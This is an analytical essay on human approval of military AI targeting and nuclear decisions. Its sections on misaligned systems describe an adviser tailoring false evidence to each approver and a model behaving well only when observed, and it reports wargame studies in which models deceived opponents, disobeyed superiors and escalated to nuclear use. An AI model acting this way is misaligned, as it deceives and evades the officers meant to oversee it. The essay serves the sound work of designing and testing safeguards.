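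The Patriot accidents are among the clearest wartime examples of people failing to correct a machine, but it is less clear how much of the failure was automation bias. If the operators ignored evidence that the aircraft were friendly, they were biased. But if they had only the system's identification and a few moments to act, even a skeptical crew might have fired, and a second officer at the same console might have done no better.

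The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

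Training crews to distrust automation might have helped the Patriot operators, but it would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely. An officer who believed the Aegis identification and could veto the attack might have saved the airliner, though a veto would also stop some justified attacks.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and generate possible targets. Early press reports said that human operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

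An opinion article in The Cipher Brief treats the rubber-stamping of AI recommendations in Gaza as an established fact, but the matter remains in dispute. The right remedy depends on the cause. If operators had too little time, the military could give them more time or fewer cases. If commanders had decided to accept uncertain identifications, longer reviews would not have helped much, and neither would a second approver bound by the same rules, because both people could follow the rules perfectly and still approve strikes on the wrong people.

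The Cipher Brief article focuses on Ukraine, where an AI system called Avengers analyzes video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. The article asks at what point exhausted analysts have too many recommendations to evaluate properly, making their validation a formality.

At its peak rate, the system identifies an asset about every 50 seconds, day and night. If each one took two minutes to check, the work would require about ten people working 40 hours a week. Having two people check each one separately would require about twenty, which an army could provide. The work would be much harder if most of the detections came during a few hours of heavy fighting, or if each check took half an hour. The volume makes rubber-stamping a serious risk in Ukraine, but figures for staffing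 and review times would be needed to tell whether it is happening.

Armies also adopt these systems to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven Smart System, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those 2,000 probably never judged a target, but some handled evidence and could have noticed something wrong. A second approver would replace only a small part of that scrutiny.

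### Minab

The Minab school strike has become a prominent example in the debate over AI targeting, but AI's part in it is undetermined. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* describes an American cruise missile strike on a school in Iran that killed 155 children and staff. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish this.

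Even if those reports are accurate, they do not show that automation bias was involved. Someone might have had a recent image of the school and trusted the platform instead. Or everyone might have relied on the same old record, so nobody had contrary evidence to ignore. An inspector general would need to know what each person saw before approving the strike, and whether planners without the platform would have used the same map data.

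The senators also cited a report that an American military operation to intercept a target was called off after US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained information invented by AI. Someone may have caught a machine's error in time, but the senators gave no operational details, so it is impossible to tell whether a human check worked or the mission ended for another reason.

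### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses raised many of these concerns at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing on September 16. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told lawmakers that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a mistake in time to prevent harm.

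Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought that policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. He warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different results. An approver who has seen such a system succeed many times may therefore have little idea when it is about to fail. Chapa also called for more AI education in the military, with specialized training for people who work on targeting and intelligence. The West Point results are consistent with that advice, though they don't show that training alone would be enough.

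The testimony is expert judgment and does not measure how often approvers accept bad advice. The Pentagon would be better placed to measure this, but Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. The Defense Department's inspector general had reported in May 2026 that the department's program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding had ended for a platform to manage data on such harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

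## Mistakes, enemy tampering and misaligned systems

In the earlier bridge example, software reported buses as tanks and the commander ordered an attack on them. The false report could have had any of three causes, and a safeguard that works against one may do little against another.

An *honest error* is a mistake that serves nobody's purpose. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system can perform much worse when conditions differ from its training, even if the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. For example, a targeting model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert. More military data may not solve the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that records from counterinsurgency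 in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to other wars.

In *enemy manipulation*, an opponent causes the false report by deceiving the sensors with decoys, poisoning the training data with false examples, or compromising the software. According to AI Frontiers, China has recently held wargames to practice for battles in which each side's AI distorts the other's view of events.

A *misaligned system* produces outputs that consistently promote an aim its operators did not set. This does not imply that the system has wishes. If developers scored a planning assistant by how often commanders accepted its proposals, training might produce a system that selects whatever evidence wins approval, regardless of whether it reflects the actual situation. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) treats such misalignment as a risk intrinsic to AI agents, which can arise without an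 outside attacker.

The categories can overlap, since an enemy who poisons training data might create a system that steers its operators toward an outcome they did not choose. When two people must approve an action, the most important factor is whether the source of the false information adapts to their checks.

### A source that adapts

The earlier figure of 0.25% for wrongful consent by two independent approvers assumes that false reports aren't selected for being convincing. If an officer starts checking the images, random errors won't become more convincing in response, but a source trying to deceive him could change the images it shows him.

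Suppose a system could present a false target in 20 ways, each with a 5% chance of convincing a given approver, and could predict exactly which ones would work. At least one would convince that approver about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the system could show the two approvers different versions, it could convince both about 41% of the time (0.64²). If both had to see the same version, it could convince both only about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.9975²⁰).

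No real system could predict people perfectly, so these figures exaggerate the danger. But the gap between 41% and 4.9% suggests an easy defense. After recording their separate judgments, the approvers should compare what the system showed them. Conflicting versions would expose the tailoring. The comparison would not help if both had seen the same false picture, so at least one approver still needs information from a source other than the system.

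Enemies adapt too, but they usually have less information about the approvers than a decision-support system does. A soldier who sets out decoys doesn't know which image made an approver hesitate. A decision-support system may receive and answer both approvers' questions in hundreds of cases, so it could learn what makes them hesitate. An enemy who has taken control of the software would have the same access.

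Adaptation also makes testing less reliable. Trials on realistic cases can measure honest mistakes, but an adaptive system might behave differently in use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares a model that behaves well only under observation to malware that stays inactive until it leaves a test environment. Its hypothetical example is a command system whose authentication logs look correct while its internal reasoning dismisses an ally's confirmation and moves toward a first strike.

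*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Arms inspectors could once tell two similar Soviet missiles apart by their neutron readings, but a model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) give no such outward sign.

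### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Honest error | Enemy manipulation | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Catches mistakes that either person can recognize | Stops one bribed or deceived officer, but not a deception that convinces both | Weak if the system can tailor what each person sees |
| Lock | Does not help once someone enters the code | Stops an intruder who controls the software but lacks the code | Stops the system from firing by itself, if it cannot reach the lock or the code |
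| Authenticated order | Does not help, because the mistaken order is genuine | Stops forged or altered orders, but not false sensor data | Stops the system from issuing orders itself, if it cannot use the signing key |
| Separate information | Strong if the sources fail in different ways | Forces the enemy to deceive both sources consistently | Strong if the system cannot influence one of the sources |

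A lock works against software that might act by itself because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the software. But if the system cannot fire without a code, the remaining way to make it fire is to persuade an officer to enter the code, so the officer's information matters more as the lock improves.

Authentication is limited in a similar way, because it stops a misaligned system from giving orders in the commander's name only if she alone can use her private key. A headquarters that lets software sign routine orders to save time loses that protection for those orders.

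Of the four, only separate information can expose a false report whatever its cause, as long as no single model prepares or selects what both approvers see.

### How persuasive AI can be

A misaligned adviser without control of a weapon would have to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems do this when researchers instruct them to. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, recruited 6,923 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI persuader.

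The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When some of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI, it still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

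The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. An army could likewise restrict how much argument a system may present to an approver, though the limited AI was still as persuasive as debaters with extra coaching.

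Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This is more worrying for approvers than the AI's lead over debaters, because their job is to notice what is false.

The experts in this study were the persuaders and their audience was online survey participants, so the study doesn't show that AI can persuade trained officers. Opinions about policy are also easier to shift than a belief that an officer can check against an image, and the AI was following instructions to persuade rather than pursuing an aim of its own. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline might matter in an election campaign, but an approver may act within minutes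 of reading a report, before the effect fades.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The copies chose among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting situations. All five escalated in some way, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

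*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's actions.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the highest rates of nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear leaders in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, a rule that randomly made some moves more extreme had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

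Payne wrote in a blog post that almost all games involved tactical nuclear use, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The widely reported claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which AI Frontiers repeats, is therefore close to the truth. However, the 95% in the paper is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing.

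Each turn, the players announced an intended action and privately chose a real one. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in at least 60% of its choices. Approvers would find it very hard to catch an adviser that was reliable in minor matters but misleading in major ones. However, the game allowed bluffing and Claude was misleading an opponent, so the result shows that it can deceive, but not that it tends to deceive its own side.

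GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. Still, a military that tested the model only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how often it could use these weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use. Eight models chose from fixed responses to 151 situations, about half of them crises, giving some 380,000 answers in total. In the crises, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time.

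Different ways of counting explain part of the gap. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest may come from differences between the models or from the set-up, since Payne's players faced opponents who also escalated.

The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This looks more like mistakes than misalignment, because a system steadily promoting one outcome would probably choose more consistently. But consistency does not guarantee safety, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

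Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that such results are no reason to restrict the models. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model. Making its output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57%. This shows that users can sometimes reduce escalation, but a test of one model in one starting situation cannot show that restrictions are unnecessary. It also suggests that an enemy who could edit a model's instructions might make it more aggressive just as easily.

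*Nuclear Deployed!* (2025) comes closer to testing for misalignment. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, some agents took catastrophic actions, deceived others without anyone inducing them to, and violated commands from superiors. Stronger reasoning often made such behavior more likely. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring it out, so its frequency in the simulations is weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

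According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted without authorization outside simulations, causing little or no real-world harm.

### Reasons for doubt, and how to test them

No public evidence shows a deployed military system deceiving its commanders. The simulations put models in a leader's place, but an AI Frontiers article argues that real leaders would neither let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons nor blindly follow its advice. Authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to share power. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations as useful for examining theories of nuclear strategy, and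 stresses that using them doesn't imply delegating decisions to machines.

These arguments are convincing about who gives a nuclear order, but less convincing about the information behind it. AI Frontiers itself warns that AI could make humans more likely to start a nuclear war by feeding them false beliefs. In conventional war, AI is already close to decisions to use force. The article reports that American forces used it to track and sort targets in Iran, where they struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. A military could keep language models away from release decisions, but it would also have to keep them out of the intelligence summaries that approvers read.

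The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems are safe, because a deceived commander might never find out, and a military might classify the incident if he did. But it isn't a sign of hidden deception either. Honest mistakes and enemy deception are much better established, so a military with a limited budget should deal with them first. Separate sources of information would also give it some protection against misalignment.

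A military could look for strategic behavior by replaying recorded cases in which it already knows the truth. It would randomly choose half to label as tests and disguise the rest as live operations. Honest errors should be about equally common in both groups. If the system made more errors in the disguised cases, it would be responding to whether it was under observation. The cause could be misalignment or hidden enemy software, and investigators would have to determine which. If the true error rates were 2% in the labeled tests and 6% in the disguised cases, the military would need about 370 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

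Finding no difference would be less informative, because the system might have recognized the disguised cases as tests. The military could also check whether the system describes the same evidence differently to each approver, and whether its errors in live operations tend to favor one outcome, such as approval of a strike. A bias toward approval could still be a mistake caused by unbalanced training data, but accounts tailored to exploit each approver's weaknesses would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

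These checks need records that the AI system cannot alter. Eurasia Review argues that a model's account of its own behavior cannot establish that the behavior was authorized. The case for doubting the danger would be much stronger if such records from several deployed systems showed errors that didn't depend on who was reading or whether the system was being tested.

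## When an approval is an exercise of human authority

A colonel who signs a stack of strike orders without reading them has used his authority in the legal sense. The orders are valid, and he is answerable for them. But his judgment had no effect on which strikes happened. An approver has decided something only if the outcome depends on the approver's judgment, meaning that if there had been a good reason to refuse, the approver would probably have recognized it and refused, and the attack would not have happened.

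### What an approver needs

Suppose software identifies a warehouse as an arms depot and recommends a strike, which a commander must approve. She knows which building the bomb will hit and how much harm to expect. A scout has watched the building and reported to her directly. She has two hours to decide, her superiors will not hold an honest refusal against her, and the aircraft cannot attack without her consent. If she approves, she has made a real decision. Changing any one of these facts could turn her approval into a formality.

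She might, for example, misunderstand what she is approving. The screen reads "Approve Warehouse 14", and she takes this to mean one bomb on one building, but her approval also lets drones attack any vehicle that leaves the site over the next six hours. She has decided about the warehouse but not about the vehicles. To decide about both, she needs to know what will happen if she agrees, including where, for how long and against what kinds of target, though she doesn't need to know how the software works.

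Now suppose she understands all this, but instead of a scout's report she has only a well-argued summary from the software that chose the target. If the software has misidentified a bakery as a depot, its summary will probably describe a depot. Some of her evidence can come from the software, as long as she also has evidence that could contradict it. Without that other evidence, she can use extra time only to reread the summary.

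A commander who had the scout's report but only 20 seconds to consider it would be no better off. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites a press report about Gaza in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, just to check that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports, but the example shows how little an approval can involve.

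Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time shortage. In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time limits how long anyone can think. In the Gaza reports, commanders caused the shortage by expecting people to keep pace with software, which had reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets a day, with one officer spending two hours on each, would take 25 officers working eight-hour days, so an army could fix this second kind of shortage with more staff or fewer targets.

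A missile's flight time limits how long a leader has to decide. AI might leave more time by detecting a launch sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers would then need time to check the detection. If the software detected the launch two minutes sooner and a proper check took three, the leader would have a minute less to decide than before.

The approver must also be able to refuse without being punished for it. If the commander in the original example were judged by how many targets she approves, she would have a reason to approve strikes she doubts, even with everything else unchanged. She may also get the blame if she overrides the software and that goes wrong, whereas she can blame the software if she follows it. A brave officer might still refuse, but nobody who receives an approval from such a headquarters can tell whether the officer believed in the strike or was protecting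 her career. An officer who rejects good targets out of laziness should still answer for it. Her superiors could judge her by how often she is right, counting wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

Finally, her refusal might change nothing, because the software could offer the warehouse to one officer after another until someone approves. If each officer independently approves 5% of the strikes that should not go ahead, the chance that at least one of ten officers approves such a strike is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Each officer could be well informed, unhurried and safe from punishment, and the procedure would still override their refusals. A better procedure would resubmit a rejected target only with new evidence, and would show the next approver the earlier refusal. Under a quorum rule, one refusal may not stop an attack, but the rule must fix in advance how many refusals will.

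Some people in a chain of command don't need to meet all these conditions. A missile crew, for example, can leave the decision to go to war to someone above it who can judge. But a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning barely has time to judge, even without AI, so older arrangements may not meet the conditions either.

### Four accounts of human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons as a way to demand more than a person's presence. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the phrase precise by adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

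*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the humans behind it, and would also have responded correctly if the facts had been different. One of their counterexamples is a program that told wolves from huskies in photos by the snow in the background. It did well on the photos it was given, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that recognized arms depots by the trucks parked outside could likewise do well in tests and then mistake a bakery for a depot when delivery trucks were there.

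*Tracing* means that investigators can trace an outcome to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and accepted responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, if an air force puts an untrained officer in charge of approving strikes, responsibility for his mistakes may trace back to whoever appointed him.

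On this account, the person in control need not be the operator. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer away from danger in a split second, and pilots normally defer to them. Human control over such a system can come from the people who designed and inspected it, and from the pilot who checked beforehand that it would let him do his duty.

Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision-support systems. They require that decision-makers be able to assess whether the system has perceived the world correctly, form an informed judgment of its recommendations, estimate the effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. To make this possible, they recommend interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes officers both familiar with the system and skeptical of it.

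The US government mostly avoids the word "control". Its policy on autonomous weapons calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains why. Constant human control of a weapon from launch to impact is nearly impossible, but a commander can exercise judgment before firing a missile that nobody can recall. The phrase is weak because it leaves the government to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

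The most recent proposal comes from Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They want human authority built into the design of military AI, which would need four properties:

- *Contestability*: authorized people can reject or override an output without disrupting the work.
- *Traceability*: they can see which model, version, data and rules shaped it.
- *Escalation*: ambiguous or high-stakes cases automatically go to a higher level of review.
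- *Non-self-execution*: an output cannot directly trigger an attack or a similarly serious action.

Engineers could build and test for these properties, which is an advantage over words like "meaningful" and "appropriate". But Wei and Shu are promoting their own design and have no experiment to support it. They worry mainly that commercial suppliers could restrict what a military does with AI. That may explain why none of the four properties guarantees the approver enough time or any evidence from outside the system.

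### A leader with one source of information

These accounts differ on a case that Lin (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Software processes satellite and radar data, classifies it as evidence of an attack under way, and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. No other person takes part, and the leader has no other information. Suppose also that the leader is free to refuse, that nothing launches without the leader's approval, and that the screen shows which model and data produced the recommendation.

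This arrangement meets Wei and Shu's standard because the leader can reject the output and see where it came from, the software cannot launch anything, and the case has already reached the highest level of review. It fails Amoroso and colleagues' standard because the leader cannot assess whether the software has identified an attack correctly. It is unclear whether the arrangement satisfies the American phrase, because the phrase doesn't specify what level of judgment would be appropriate.

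For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, much depends on what the software would report if there were no attack. Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 test data for a real attack, because realistic test data looks just like the real thing. Such a system would fail the tracking condition. (An AI system that also received the satellite data that exposed the false alarm might have noticed the conflict.)

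Suppose engineers made the software extremely good at telling false alarms from attacks, and that they and the officials who deployed it understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it. The tracking and tracing conditions could then both hold, even though the leader still had no independent information. Amoroso and colleagues would still have to reject the arrangement.

Their verdict is the more useful one for judging the leader's approval. The leader's agreement adds nothing to the software's conclusion about whether an attack is under way. Even if the warning is true, the leader must still choose between a large response, a small one and none. Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in that choice. But in a false alarm, a merciful leader who believes the warning may still order a small nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked.

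The arrangement would be much better by Amoroso and colleagues' standard if it included an officer who could read the radar data directly and had time to warn the leader. Adding that officer would not change any of Wei and Shu's four properties, which suggests that their list should also require separate evidence.

### What governments have promised

Lin writes that his automated chain technically keeps a human in the loop. Whether it would satisfy official pledges depends on their wording. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, collects the main texts. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. If interpreting satellite data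 is critical to informing the president, a warning chain with no people in it would break that promise.

At a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, more than 60 countries endorsed a nonbinding text with similar wording. They included France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed more narrowly on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lin's chain would satisfy that wording, because the leader makes the decision.

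| Text | What needs a human | Would a warning chain with no people in it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Probably not |
| Military AI summit, 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing a government's decision | Probably not |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
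| US defense law for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Probably |

The American law is weaker than some summaries suggest. Section 1638 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", which Congress normally uses to express a view rather than impose a duty. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes the section as a directive to keep nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", but the text it quotes does not contain that phrase.

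Some members of Congress wanted a firmer rule, and a 2023 bill would have prohibited spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists Section 1638 but no such ban. It also records that in May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

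No government has explained exactly what these promises require. Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human control. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. "Informing" is the hardest word to interpret. The association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyze huge streams of data. If an analyst reads the software's output before it goes to the president, the government could claim that a human was in the loop, even if the analyst could not check that output.

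Diplomacy has helped keep the promises vague. The United States put the pledge into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it by November after consulting its allies (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). In SIPRI's later report, Su and colleagues add that officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that the pledge might make human decisions to use such weapons seem legitimate. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. That criticism is fair, but it could equally be a reason to define the phrase.

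### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that these pledges create a false sense of security because a person's presence doesn't guarantee a low risk. They propose that governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year, and judge any combination of people and software by whether it stays below that limit.

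The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. Early American rules prescribed particular safety features. By 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also set a benchmark for results: a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The commission illustrates this approach with skydiving. A regulator could require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet and let the designer choose between a rip cord and an automatic device.

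To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a failure and traces whether each safeguard catches it. Saltini and Pan suggest starting with software that invents evidence of an attack. Suppose this happens once in ten years. Automatic checks miss one false report in 100, officers miss one in 100 of those that get through, and the leader orders a launch on one in 100 of the rest. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. But if the officers rely on the same data as the automatic checks, they might miss half of the reports that get through. The risk would then be 50 times higher, or one in 200,000.

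The method counts human approval only to the extent that it reduces risk. An officer who approves everything does not lower the calculated risk at all, whatever her rank. This makes the method a clear improvement on a pledge that an officer will be present.

A serious objection is that nobody can measure the risk of such rare events. Eighty years without an accidental launch would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about one in 27 per year. Confirming a risk of one in 10 million per year in the same way would take about 30 million years. The estimate therefore has to come from the individual steps. A military can count false reports and use exercises to measure how many its officers catch. The leader's step is much harder to measure, because there have been few nuclear crises and no exercise can make a leader truly believe that the country is about to be destroyed.

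Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organizational factors poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would reveal that a promise of human control is inadequate, but a failed attempt would show only that nobody knows how safe these systems are, with or without human control. The stronger argument for the method is that comparing arrangements is easier than estimating absolute risk. A military could learn that officers miss five times as many false reports under one arrangement as under another, without knowing the overall risk of war.

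Saltini and Pan object that rigid rules on AI would be hard to enforce between rivals, but a numerical limit would have the same problem, because each government would have to trust the other's secret estimates. Lin thinks agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces could not be verified even with highly intrusive inspections.

People and software tend to err in different ways, so an officer with her own evidence can reduce the overall risk even if she is less accurate than the software. Amoroso and colleagues note that researchers have found inputs that fool AI systems but that people would handle easily. A supporter of the limit could still argue that requiring a human who errs more often than the software would sometimes make accidents more likely. If accidents were all that mattered, this would be a good argument for removing the human in those cases.

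The limit also covers only accidents. A fully automatic system with a one in 100 million chance of accidental launch per year would easily satisfy it. In a real attack, that system could retaliate with nuclear weapons without anyone deciding at the time that retaliation was right. A government that wants a person to make that decision has to require it separately.

A military could use exercises to test whether its approvers are really deciding. Staff would mix reports they knew to be false with true ones, then give some officers two hours and a separate source, and others 20 seconds and the software's own summary. If both groups approved the same share of the false reports, the extra time and evidence would not have made approval a more effective check.

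## Which decisions of conventional AI-enabled forces could need a second key

Governments designed the nuclear safeguards for weapons they guard closely and hope never to use, but conventional forces increasingly rely on cheap weapons they use every day. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such weapons across the American military. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

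A coded lock could add a lot to the price of a small drone, though it adds almost nothing to the price of a warhead. Slow procedures also hinder a force more when it fights often. A missile crew may never receive a launch order, but Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, summarizing a Washington Post article, reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Ordinary jamming can also cut off a drone near the front, whereas nuclear forces have radio links meant to survive a nuclear attack.

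A mistaken drone strike usually does far less harm than a nuclear weapon would, so a force can accept a higher risk of error in each attack. But the harm adds up when thousands of drones run the same software, because one fault or bad order can affect all of them. A second key is therefore most useful for decisions that govern many attacks at once.

### Why a key for every shot fails

Suppose an army sends out 3,000 drones, and each proposes an attack about once every five hours, for a total of about 600 proposals an hour. If two approvers each spend one minute on every proposal, 20 people would have to work without pause to keep up. Three shifts would take 60 people, and a queue would still form whenever many proposals arrived at once.

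One minute is also too short for most of the checks that make an approval meaningful. If each decision took five minutes, the army would need 100 approvers on duty. If each took two hours, as the commander had in the earlier warehouse example, it would need 2,400. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping". Over an eight-hour day without a break, that operator would have about 29 seconds per recommendation.

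Two-person approval is more manageable at the pace of recent air campaigns. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so 14 people on duty would be enough for two approvers to spend ten minutes each on every target. An air force could staff that for planned strikes on buildings, where a ten-minute delay usually matters little. It would not work for a large drone force, or for defense against missiles that arrive within minutes.

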